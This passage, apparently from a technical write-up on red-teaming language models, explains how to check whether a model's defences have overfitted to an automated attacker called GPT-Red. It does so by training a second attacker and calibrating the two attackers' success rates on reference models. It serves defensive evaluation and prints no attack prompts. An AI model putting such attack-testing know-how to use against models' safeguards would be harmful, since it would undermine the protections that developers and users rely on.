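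Training a second attacker as strong as GPT-Red would take a lot of computing power, since OpenAI used about as much to train GPT-Red as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. A second attacker trained with less would probably be weaker, and its success rate might be low for that reason alone. The tester can partly correct for this by limiting GPT-Red's attempts so that both attackers succeed equally often on reference models that neither helped to train. If the second attacker then succeeds much more often than GPT-Red against the defended model, the defence has probably overfitted to GPT-Red.
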